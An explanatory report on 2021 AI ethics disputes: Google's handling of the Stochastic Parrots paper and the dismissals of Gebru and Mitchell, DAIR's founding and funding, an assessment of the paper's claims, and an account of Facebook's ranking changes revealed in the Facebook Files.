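# AI ethics and algorithmic fairness in 2021: Stochastic Parrots, DAIR and the Facebook Files

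## AI ethics research, the dismissals at Google and the founding of DAIR

AI ethics is the study of how artificial intelligence affects people and what its makers and users owe those people. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, its most technical branch, study whether automated systems treat groups of people unequally and how to measure and reduce the difference. In December 2020, this small academic field became the subject of a public dispute over who may study AI systems, who may publish the findings and who sets the rules. The dispute continued through 2021.

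In a 2018 project called Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph of the face. The services were wrong up to 35% of the time on darker-skinned women and almost never on white men, according to a summary in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. A single accuracy score would have hidden this gap, which is why fairness researchers report errors for each group. Simonite (2021) writes in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that the likely cause was the use of training photographs from the web, which showed too many men and too many white and Western people.

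The field's main academic meeting is the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which grew in part out of a workshop first held in 2014. Many leading researchers worked for the companies whose products they studied. Few universities could match those companies' data and computing power, and jobs elsewhere were scarcer and paid less. The arrangement could work. Gender Shades embarrassed Microsoft while Gebru worked there, yet Microsoft's research lab put the press coverage on its homepage.

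The dispute at Google was about language models, which are trained to predict missing or following words in text and can then generate text. Google was already using one, BERT, in its search engine, and in June 2020 OpenAI had drawn wide attention with a much larger one, GPT-3.

### How Google stopped a paper

Gebru joined Google in September 2018 to co-lead its Ethical AI team of about a dozen people with Margaret Mitchell, the team's founder. Two years later, she and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, began a paper on the risks of ever larger language models, titled "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" They use "stochastic parrot" to describe a language model as a system that joins word sequences by probability, without reference to meaning. In *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, the slides for a later talk, Bender (2022) describes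 the paper as a survey with no new data or experiments, which seven co-authors put together in time for FAccT's 7 October deadline.

Google researchers need the company's approval before they submit a paper to an outside venue. Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, wrote in an email to staff, which Platformer published in full, that internal reviewers require two weeks but had only one day with this paper, and that it was approved and submitted before they responded. Bender also says the paper was approved before submission, through an internal step called "pub-approve". Google thus approved the paper in October and reversed its decision in November. Before the reversal, Gebru had told both the communications department and Dean about the paper, and Dean had replied that he would "definitely learn from reading it".

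Gebru learned of the reversal on the Thursday before Thanksgiving. In a video meeting called at short notice, Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names by 27 November. The objections were in a confidential document that Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, could read to her but not give her, and nobody would tell her who had written it. Gebru spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply that asked how she might revise the paper. In an interview with MIT Technology Review (2020) two weeks after her exit, she recalled that Kacholia responded by asking her to confirm that she had carried out the order. Google later told Simonite that the reason for the secrecy was that managers feared Gebru would spread the feedback around the company.

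Anonymous reviewers reject papers at every academic conference, and a company may reasonably want to check what its employees publish under its name. But an academic whose paper is rejected can answer the reviewers or try another conference. Gebru answered and received no reply on the substance, and submitting to another conference would not have changed her employer's order.

Google seems to have rarely ordered researchers to withdraw a paper outright, but lighter interference was common. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that public relations and policy staff had "watered down" her team's results before. Managers had held up the company's first paper on fairness in machine learning, in 2016, for months while they debated whether Google should enter the subject at all. Soon after Gebru left, the researcher Nicholas Carlini complained in an internal email that company lawyers had altered a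 paper on language models to play down the problems it reported and remove references to Google's own technology. One employee with experience of the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising, Google's oldest and most powerful businesses. Other researchers said that they could usually work through managers' objections.

Dean wrote that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it left out recent research on making the models more efficient and less biased. FAccT accepted it on 22 December. Newspapers had covered the story by then, but Bender notes that the main reviewers had finished their work before it broke, and so judged the paper without knowing who wrote it. Their verdict doesn't settle whether Dean's criticisms had merit, but it suggests that they were the kind authors normally address in revision.

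On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she offered Kacholia to take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave once she had had time to prepare her team. In the second, sent to an internal mailing list for women in Google's AI lab and their allies, she accused the company of silencing marginalised people and advised her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because "it doesn't make a difference". Kacholia replied the next day, refusing the deal and ending Gebru's employment immediately. She added that parts of the second email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

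Gebru calls her departure a firing and Google called it a resignation. She had said in writing that she would leave if Google refused her terms, which it was free to do. But she had proposed to leave later, on a date still to be agreed, and Google brought the date forward and complained about her conduct, which is much closer to a dismissal. By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition that called it "unprecedented research censorship". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, promised to look into the circumstances, in an internal email that Columbia Journalism Review quoted.

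When the final version of the Stochastic Parrots paper was due on 22 January 2021, Google was still refusing to let its employees appear as authors. The author list, reproduced in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*, reads Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Gebru could use her own name because she no longer worked at Google, while "Shmargaret Shmitchell" is a thinly disguised Margaret Mitchell. Three more Google researchers, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, are missing from the list, but Bender names them in her slides.

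### Mitchell's dismissal and the changes at Google

By the day of that deadline, Mitchell could no longer open her work email. After Gebru's exit, she had begun to document how the company had treated her colleague. Sources inside Google told Simonite that Mitchell wrote a script to retrieve notes about incidents she considered discriminatory from her corporate Gmail account. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* also cites a source who described a search of company correspondence for evidence to support Gebru.

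Around 19 January, Google's security software detected the activity and locked Mitchell out. The company said in a statement that an account had "exfiltrated thousands of files" and shared them with several outside accounts (Kahn, 2021, *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher*). The lock-out lasted about a month. Mitchell belonged to the newly formed Alphabet Workers Union, which said it was "concerned" that Google was retaliating against her (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*).

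On 18 February Google announced a new organisation for responsible AI under Marian Croak, one of its most senior Black executives. She had heard about the Parrots paper while Gebru was writing it and had asked for a copy. According to VentureBeat, the reorganisation put about 100 engineers from ten teams under her, including the Ethical AI team. The National (2021) reported that some of that team's members felt blindsided. On 19 February Google dismissed Mitchell in a message to her personal email address.

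Google said it had fired Mitchell for "multiple violations" of its code of conduct and security policies, including moving confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Her lawyers said Google had fired her for raising concerns about race and gender equity. Mitchell wrote that Gebru's firing had been traumatic for the whole team and that "we are being increasingly punished for that trauma".

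Both accounts could be true. Notes about discriminatory incidents will name colleagues, so a program that copies them may well copy private data. Most large companies would treat transferring thousands of files to outside accounts as a serious breach, whatever the purpose. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether Google would have dismissed a less troublesome manager for the same act. Alex Hanna, a researcher on the team, thought it would not have. She accused the company of a double standard and alluded to executives accused of sexual misconduct, one of whom had left with a reported $90 million in severance.

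Google finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit on the day it dismissed Mitchell. It announced policy changes but did not publish the findings, Axios reported. Google promised to consider progress on diversity when assessing executives, and to double the number of human resources staff working on employee retention. Dean told staff he was sorry that the company had not handled the matter "with more sensitivity", but he did not apologise to Gebru directly. At a staff meeting later that day he accepted "some amount of responsibility". Gebru's book-length account, *Deep Unlearning*, is due in February 2027.

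The dispute had started over research review. Gebru had wanted to know who reviewed a paper and by what process, but the company moved away from that request. Dean promised researchers firmer guidance on Google's "research goals and priorities". A source at the company told Simonite this meant that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams.

Outside the company, the dismissals mostly damaged Google's reputation. FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship of its 2021 conference. Michael Ekstrand, who co-chaired sponsorship, told VentureBeat that the executive committee thought the sponsorship was against the conference's interests, and he also confirmed the decision to Inside Higher Ed. In May the organisers of Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021), three groups that support under-represented researchers, condemned the dismissals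 and voiced concern about keeping Google Research as a sponsor. Luke Stark, a Canadian academic, turned down a $60,000 grant from Google. Bengio, who had managed both women, resigned after 14 years and went to Apple. Gebru described him as horrified by the way Google treated her.

### An institute outside the companies

Gebru told MIT Technology Review that companies' ethics researchers needed labour and whistleblower protection, and that the field needed places to work other than corporations and DARPA, the US military's research agency. On 2 December 2021, exactly a year after her exit from Google, she launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

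DAIR's launch statement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), lists the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundation as funders. The opening budget was $3.7 million, according to TNW's *Can Timnit Gebru’s new lab challenge big tech’s control over AI research?* (2021). DAIR began under a fiscal sponsor, a nonprofit that lends a new project its legal status and administration. The sponsor, Code for Science & Society, announced the arrangement in *The Distributed AI Research Institute joins CS&S*.

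"Distributed" in DAIR's name refers first of all to the staff, who stay where they live. Gebru reasoned that research rooted in a community makes little sense if the researchers must move to Silicon Valley to do it. By the end of 2023 the team worked from 14 countries on three continents.

For DAIR's first project, Raesetje Sefala, a fellow at the institute, built a collection of satellite images for studying racial segregation in South African neighbourhoods over time, including the townships to which apartheid governments had confined Black residents. Computer vision, software that interprets images, could then track changes in land use across a whole region. Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* reported that in one area with many poor residents, most of the land that was vacant in 2011 had become wealthy housing by 2017. DAIR planned to make the data public, and it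 describes this kind of work as giving marginalised groups evidence to argue for change.

The institute calls itself independent, and it is largely independent of the companies it studies, but the foundations that fund it have their own agendas and can withdraw their support. Gebru raised this problem at the start. In an opinion article quoted by Tech Brew, she wrote that the technology leaders "who push out people like me" also control big philanthropy, and that antagonising a funder would put her colleagues' jobs at risk as well as her own. In a letter for DAIR's second anniversary in December 2023, under the heading "Maintaining our independence", she wrote that DAIR had been lucky so far but that she expected it to upset someone powerful in the nonprofit world sooner or later. She announced that it would try out other sources of income over the following two years.

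Foundation money was still important to DAIR in 2025. The Ford Foundation approved $1.25 million for January 2025 to September 2026 (grant page, *General Support*), and the MacArthur Foundation gave $800,000 over 22 months (*The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*). Together, the grants provide a little over $1.1 million a year from two of DAIR's four original funders, so DAIR remains vulnerable if either decides to stop funding it.

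Still, this control is looser than what Gebru faced at Google. Both grants are general support, which funds the organisation as a whole, and DAIR chooses its own projects. A foundation can decline to renew a grant, but it has no routine step for approving papers. In late 2023 DAIR publicly condemned the war in Gaza as a genocide, a position few technology organisations took, and the Ford and MacArthur grants came after that. The two renewals are some evidence, though thin, that DAIR can take such a position without losing its funding.

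DAIR's size is the more obvious limit. By the time GPT-3 appeared, Microsoft had put a billion dollars into OpenAI, about 270 times DAIR's opening budget. DAIR cannot train the largest models to study them, and it has chosen work that doesn't require them. In 2023 it published 15 papers, book chapters, opinion articles and reports, including a study with artists of how image generators affect their livelihoods. *Driven Down*, a 2025 report on Amazon's delivery drivers, draws on in-depth interviews with drivers. It was written by Adrienne Williams, a former driver herself, Sandra Barcenas, and Alex Hanna, who had moved to DAIR from Google's Ethical AI team. According to the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, they found that Amazon used surveillance technology to intensify the work and punish drivers unevenly, and that it exposed them to wage theft and unsafe conditions. Such interviews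 are good for showing how a system affects the people under it, but they cannot measure how common each abuse is among the nearly 400,000 drivers that Futurism counts.

DAIR is also building its own computing cluster. Gebru (2026) writes in *Frugal AI* that it has a one-time cost of $400,000, compared with almost $2 million a year for equivalent cloud services. On those figures, the cluster pays for itself in under three months if DAIR and the groups it shares the cluster with keep it busy. It is meant for small models that each do one task. Gebru argues that a narrow task has a defined output, so people can tell when the model fails. She contrasts such models with Whisper, an OpenAI model that both transcribes and translates speech, which turned a remark about a necklace into one about a "terror knife" and killing people.

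One bad transcript doesn't show how often this happens. Gebru also acknowledges the commercial difficulty. When Meta announced a single model that translates 200 languages, investors told small African language companies to close, and customers asked them to come back when they covered more languages. She proposes that these companies share data and offer their tools through a common interface, which would give customers more languages without a giant model. It is unclear whether enough companies will join or whether their tools can keep up.

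This attention to present harms also separates Gebru and her co-authors from AI safety researchers, many of whom worry most about future systems that people cannot control. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute cited the Parrots paper in an open letter that called for a pause in developing AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The paper's four listed authors replied that they supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They argued in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms are already here and "follow from the acts of people and corporations", so regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

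## What the Stochastic Parrots paper argued, and how its claims have held up

"Stochastic Parrots", the paper that Google tried to stop, combines a survey with an argument. Bender and her co-authors presented it at FAccT in March 2021. The largest models in their table were GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns), and Google's GShard and Switch-C, with 600 billion and 1.6 trillion. BERT, which the table dates to 2019, had 340 million. Over the same two years, the training text for the largest models grew from the low hundreds of gigabytes to 745 gigabytes.

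"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" examined the harms of building ever larger language models and who bears them. It argued that training is expensive, that web text is a skewed sample of humanity, that language models have no access to meaning, and that people will be harmed by reading the output as if somebody meant it.

### Cost

The environmental argument relies on a 2019 estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that developing one translation model emitted 284 tonnes of CO2, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. Most of the model's emissions came from neural architecture search, in which a computer tests many model designs to find a good one. Strubell's group also estimated that a gain of 0.1 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, cost about $150,000 in computing.

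Bender and her co-authors also point out that climate change hits poor and marginalised communities first, and that those communities benefit least from language technology. They ask whether it is fair for residents of the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, to suffer the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody builds comparable ones for Dhivehi, their language.

Dean had objected that the paper ignored gains in efficiency. In April 2021, a month after the conference, Google published its numbers in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021). Patterson's group found that the search whose emissions Strubell's group had estimated produced 3.2 tonnes, so the figure in the Parrots paper was 88 times too high. Google's researchers had tested the candidate designs on a small substitute task and scaled up only the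 good ones. Their original paper did not make this obvious, and Strubell's group assumed full-size runs. That mistake alone made the estimate 18.7 times too high for an average organisation, and Google's efficient chips and data centres account for the rest.

The number was badly wrong, but that is a weak reason for blocking the paper in November 2020, because Google had not yet published the correction, which Dean co-wrote and which came from Google's own records. The final version of the Parrots paper also discusses tools for measuring models' energy use and ways to make models smaller.

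The same Google study estimates that training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes, almost twice the figure it corrected. The Parrots paper used a bad example, but training the most prominent model of the day did emit hundreds of tonnes. A full passenger jet emits about as much in three round trips between San Francisco and New York. That is a lot for one computer program, though very little compared with the emissions of an industry. The question about the Maldives applies whatever the exact figure, but it matters more if emissions are higher.

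Bender and her co-authors also expected that inference, or running a finished model, might use more energy than training in the long run. This has held up well. Inference took about three fifths of Google's machine-learning energy in a 2022 analysis cited in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). According to *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026), inference now accounts for the vast majority of AI's energy use.

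A single prompt can use little electricity. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt in Google's Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, less than nine seconds of television and 33 times less than a year earlier. At that rate, the electricity used to train GPT-3 would cover about 5.4 billion prompts, which a billion users would use up if they sent six each.

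The median prompt is also a short chat, whereas agents plan and carry out long tasks. In the tests for *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), an agent working one step at a time used 63 times more energy per token (a word or piece of a word) than a fully loaded server answering many requests at once. Efficiency has improved as fast as Google said it would, and total energy use now depends mostly on how much people ask the models to do.

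### Training data

Bender and her co-authors find that even a collection of web pages large enough to train GPT-3 leaves out many people's points of view. They trace the text from its writers to the training set and show that some people are excluded at every stage.

Young people and people in rich countries are more likely to be online. Among those online, a narrow group writes on the sites that developers favour: surveys put women and girls at 8.8 to 15% of Wikipedia's contributors, and in 2016 men made up 67% of Reddit's users in the United States. Some people leave these sites or lose their accounts. One researcher documented cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats while the senders kept their accounts. Others, such as older people who blog about age discrimination, write elsewhere, but few sites link to their pages, so web crawlers are less likely to find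 them.

Filters remove more text. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected pages that Reddit users had linked to. For GPT-3, it started from Common Crawl, a huge archive of the web, and trained a classifier to keep the pages that most resembled those collected for GPT-2. Reddit users' choices therefore influenced which pages were kept from the wider web. Google cleaned a collection it used for Switch-C by dropping every page that contained any of about 400 banned words. Most of the words are about sex, and the list probably removed a lot of pornography. But it includes "twink", slang for a young gay man, so it also removed pages that LGBTQ people had written for each other.

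The evidence for each stage is decent and shows the direction in which the data is skewed. But "Stochastic Parrots" acknowledges that nobody had measured how much the filters removed, so the size of the skew was still unknown.

Testing the finished model for bias only partly helps. Auditors rely on automated tools that have their own biases. For example, Perspective, a program that scores text for toxicity, gave higher scores to sentences that merely mentioned marginalised groups. Auditors also have to know which groups to test for, and most of the studies the paper cites start from American categories of race and gender.

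"Stochastic Parrots" also warned of "value-lock", in which a model trained on older text keeps older framings in circulation after social movements have changed how people talk. As Black Lives Matter grew, for example, Wikipedia editors rewrote articles on past police shootings, but a model trained before then has only the earlier versions. The paper questioned whether even large companies could afford to retrain often enough to keep up. This looks like its weakest forecast, since Anthropic alone went from Claude 4 to Claude Fable 5 in little more than a year. But a new model can still learn mostly from old text, so the problem remains, though it is smaller.

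"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses the term "documentation debt" for the problem of datasets that are undocumented and too large to document afterwards. Without documentation, outsiders cannot trace a model's faults to its data or hold anyone responsible for them. The paper recommends that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as that budget can cover.

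Hardly any large developer works this way. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 items of information about their main model. The average score was 41, down from 58 the year before, though part of the drop comes from a harder test, which kept only nine of the old items unchanged. The most relevant items here are the 34 on what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. The average company disclosed about nine of these, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI disclosed at most three each, and Mistral and Midjourney disclosed none.

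IBM disclosed all 34, which suggests that thorough documentation is feasible for a company that wants it. Most companies seem not to want it, since only seven of the 23 that the team approached sent a report, compared with 14 of 19 in 2024. Copyright is probably one reason, because a list of sources helps anyone who wants to sue, and Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion.

Models that anyone can download are not much better on this point. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable releases, none of which came with the full data recipe that the standard definition of open source AI requires. A Swiss public consortium has shown that this is possible by releasing a national model with its data and training code.

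### Meaning

The paper takes its name from an argument that Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist, had already published in 2020. They reasoned that a language pairs forms, such as marks on a page, with meanings, which involve something outside the language, namely the world and what a speaker wants to get across. A language model's training data contains only the forms, so they concluded that text prediction "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", as quoted in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021).

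They illustrated this with a thought experiment about an octopus, which Guerzhoy (2024) retells for students in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and starts to answer in place of one of the people. It manages small talk, but when the other person sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can't give a useful reply because it has no experience of coconuts or catapults.

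The 2021 paper also argues that the output reads well anyway because people build a rough picture of a text's writer and what the writer is trying to say, even when there is no writer. When asked about a Russian mercenary group, GPT-3 produced a fluent career history of its leader, and a reader naturally imagines an informed author behind it. On this view, the stochastic parrot is only "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". Some test results supported this view. Researchers who removed accidental clues from benchmarks of language understanding found that models had been relying on them.

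Early critics mostly disputed the definitions. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* accepts the proof if "meaning" is the relation between language and an outside reality, but notes that there are other mainstream definitions. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) makes a similar point about "understanding", arguing that text is obviously enough for structural knowledge and obviously not enough for physical skills. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) objects that the octopus test shares severe drawbacks with Alan Turing's original test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell it from a human.

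The paper's claim that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world" is easier to test. Kenneth Li and colleagues did so in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a small model to predict the next move in written records of Othello, a board game, without giving it the rules or any indication that there was a board. They then trained separate classifiers that could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal in the new position.

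So a system that learns only from forms can build and use a model of what those forms describe. How far this carries over to language is less certain. An Othello board has 64 squares and the list of moves determines the position, while ordinary text leaves out most of the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) surveys a wider range of evidence and argues that statistical regularities in text alone can encode implicit grounding.

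In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, The Decoder reported. The conjecture dates from 1946 and concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The model had no existing disproof to copy, so the Stochastic Parrots paper's phrase "haphazardly stitching" is not a good description of a system that can find one.

This doesn't refute Bender and Koller, whose argument was about systems that learn only by predicting text. Today's systems are also trained by attempting problems and getting feedback on whether their answers are right. An octopus that was told whether its catapult designs worked would differ from the one in Bender and Koller's story. Many systems can also run programs or search the web, and eight of the 13 main models in the transparency index take images as input. Mathematics also suits a machine that manipulates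 forms, because a computer can check a formal proof without using its meaning. The argument may well be sound under its own definitions, but it has lost most of its relevance to the products people use.

Bender has not softened her view. *The AI Con* (2025), which she wrote with Alex Hanna of DAIR, calls chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". Her case is strongest on intention. Representing an Othello board internally is not the same as intending to communicate, and neither the interpretability work nor the mathematics shows that language models have such an intention.

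### Harm

The last argument combines skewed data with readers' readiness to find meaning. A model learns associations from text in which privileged people are overrepresented. Some of these associations appear as slurs. Others are subtle, such as "woman doctor", which implies that doctors are normally men, or "tantrum" for a woman's account of sexism. When people publish output containing these associations, it hurts readers from the groups it demeans and confirms the prejudices of other readers, who may act on them. Developers then collect the published text as training data for the next model.

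The early links in this chain had good support in 2021. Researchers had shown that BERT linked mentions of disability with negative words, and that models like GPT-3 could turn harmless prompts into toxic text. The later links were a forecast, and the paper does not measure how much machine-written text changes what readers believe or do. Developers now deliberately feed some model-written text back into training data. They can check this text first, but the low disclosure scores mean that outsiders rarely know whether they do.

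The paper also describes more direct harms. Two researchers had GPT-3 write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, and an extremist group could use such text to fill a recruitment forum with imaginary members. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The translation was fluent, so nothing in it showed that it was wrong.

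In all these cases, people can be held to account for falsehoods they write, but no one may be responsible for whether a model's text is true. This part of the argument has held up best because it doesn't depend on how capable the model is. Even if a system understood everything it wrote, the problem would remain until a company accepted responsibility for the text or the law assigned that responsibility.

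### Goldberg's criticism and the replies

Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on language, published the most substantial early response, *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). He endorsed most of the paper and recommended reading it. His first complaint was about the title, which asks whether language models can be too big. He argued that the paper's concerns have nothing to do with size, because a small model can also be wasteful, learn from bad text and produce racist output. He added that people might wrongly conclude that small models are safe.

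Figures from Patterson and colleagues support Goldberg's view that emissions are not simply a matter of model size. Training Google's GShard, which has 619 billion parameters, emitted 4.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, because each word activates only a small part of the model, while training T5, which has 11 billion, emitted 47 tonnes. But Goldberg overstated his case when he said that not a single concern in the paper was about size, since the paper cites evidence that larger models more readily leak personal information from their training data. Gebru also replied that she and her co-authors counted the size of the dataset as part of the size of the model. Goldberg answered that they had shown only that a large dataset is not enough, and had given no reason to think one could be too large. Documentation debt seems to be such a reason, since by definition it arises when a dataset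 becomes too large for anyone to describe.

He also complained that the paper takes a political side, "north-american and left-leaning", without admitting that there is another. He thought it at least as legitimate for a model to reflect language as people use it. A filter for abuse has to recognise slurs, historians want the prejudices of their sources intact, and novelists write unpleasant characters.

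Several readers replied that Goldberg was attacking a position the paper does not take. Its section on harm describes what may follow if a model produces such text, and does not call for keeping every slur out of the training data. Goldberg added a note the next day accepting that the paper could be read that way. Another commenter said that scraped web text is a poor record of how people talk, and that GPT-3's tendency to link Muslims with violence misrepresents about two billion people. Goldberg agreed that the data represents only itself, and that current models distort even the data. He still preferred to deal with the problem in the application rather than in the language model.

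Roman Werpachowski had a more practical worry about the remedy, which was that small datasets can miss small groups altogether and curators bring their own prejudices. His example was a German credit dataset, popular in fairness research, whose 1,000 entries are very unlikely to contain much information about the Sorbs, a Slavic minority of about 60,000 people.

The industry has largely followed Goldberg's view. Developers gather as much text as they can, then use further training and product filters to suppress what they don't want. This is cheaper than curation and keeps rare material in the training data. It also lets a few companies decide what counts as unwanted, a political question that each side had accused the other of hiding.

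### The recommendations

Bender and her co-authors asked researchers to weigh environmental impact and financial cost before starting a project, curate and document their data, consult the people a system might hurt, and look for methods that don't need ever larger models. They also proposed "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why.

"Stochastic Parrots" considered what people might lose if the field slowed down. For instance, better language models had improved the speech recognition that deaf people use for captions. The paper argued that the largest models were too slow for live captions anyway, and that speech researchers had other ways to make progress.

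The request for energy figures won the most agreement, including from Google. Patterson and colleagues recommended in 2021 that papers on large models report energy use and emissions. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues added that outside estimates had been wrong by factors of 100 to 100,000 where the original papers gave no figures. Developers have reported these figures inconsistently. Google's figure for Gemini prompts leaves out training, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training energy in 2024 but stopped doing so in 2025.

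Something like the pre-mortem the paper recommended has become routine. Wan and colleagues found that companies now run many tests for risks before they release a model, though outsiders can seldom repeat them. The European Union has made some data documentation a legal duty, but few companies document their data as thoroughly as the paper recommended. The field has continued to pursue scale.

"Stochastic Parrots" warned most sharply about software that imitates people, less than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It called such imitation "a bright line in ethical AI development" and said researchers should understand the effects on society before anyone crossed it.

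## How Facebook's ranking system worked, and what its internal research found

Bender and her co-authors had to rely on published research. Facebook's researchers knew far more about the system they studied, because they could survey its users and run experiments on the live product. But they wrote for colleagues, and outsiders read most of their findings only because an employee copied the documents.

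Frances Haugen was a product manager on Facebook's Civic Integrity team, which dealt with political content and elections. She left in 2021 with more than 1,300 internal documents, according to *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues. The documents include research reports, proposals, presentations and staff discussions. The Wall Street Journal began publishing a series based on them, called the Facebook Files, in September 2021. Haugen then identified herself on television, and in October she told a Senate subcommittee that the company put profit ahead of its users' safety. She also filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors. Later in October, 17 US news organisations reported on redacted copies that her lawyers had given to Congress, according to CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show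 execs knew platform spread misinformation*.

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that October, called the documents a "curated selection" that misrepresented its work. Haugen did choose what to copy, and members of integrity teams, whose job was to look for problems, wrote many of the documents. Brian Boland, a former executive, told CBS News that the documents matched his experience, though he had left over worries about polarisation and was hardly neutral. Because of this selection, the documents are better evidence of how the system worked than of how typical its failures were.

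### The 2018 change

The News Feed is the scroll of posts people see when they open Facebook. It once ran in chronological order, but by 2018 a ranking system chose the posts and their order, using a person's friends, groups and page likes, among other things. People spent most of their time on Facebook in the feed, and the company sold that attention to advertisers.

In 2017, comments, likes and reshares all fell. "Original broadcast" posts, the personal news people write themselves, had been declining for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped the decline. Staff feared that people might eventually leave. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, by Hagey and Horwitz in the Journal's series, is the best account of what the company did next. It quotes a data scientist who admitted in 2020 that Facebook's teams "never really figured out why metrics declined". They suspected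 that video and other professional content had crowded out posts by friends.

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the teams that built the feed would change their goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with other people, and he said he expected time on Facebook to fall. He did not mention the fear of losing users, which appeared as another reason in internal memos and training videos. The two reasons were compatible because, as an employee said in one of the videos, people will probably leave an app that is bad for them.

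To pursue the goal, Facebook needed to measure it. The measure was meaningful social interactions (MSI), which gave each interaction with a post a number of points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction (such as the "love" or "angry" emoji), reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then applied multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

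Suppose a photograph of a new baby gets 100 likes and 2 significant comments. Without multipliers, it scores 100 + 60 = 160 points. A post attacking a politician gets 20 likes, 10 angry reactions and 10 significant comments, so it scores 20 + 50 + 300 = 370. The political post scores more than twice as high with 40 interactions as the photograph does with 102. The formula doesn't distinguish between friendly and hostile comments.

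Hagey and Horwitz describe the points as a way to measure success, which is slightly different from a ranking rule. Facebook can count a post's points only after people have seen it, but it has to decide beforehand whom to show the post to, so its ranking system relies on predictions. In simplified form, the system estimates how likely a viewer is to like, react to, comment on or reshare a post, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results. Posts with higher totals go nearer the top of the viewer's feed.

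If the points above are used as weights, a post with a 50% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment from a viewer scores 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a comment scores 0.1 + 1.5 = 1.6, so it appears higher up, even though the viewer is five times more likely to like the first post. The real weights may have differed from the points, and the system used other signals too, but a large reward for comments will favour posts that people argue about.

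### What Facebook's researchers found

The change did what Facebook intended. In tests from August 2018, time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to one memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful.

Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt that the quality of their feeds had decreased. Hagey and Horwitz give no sample sizes or percentages, so the size of the drop is unclear.

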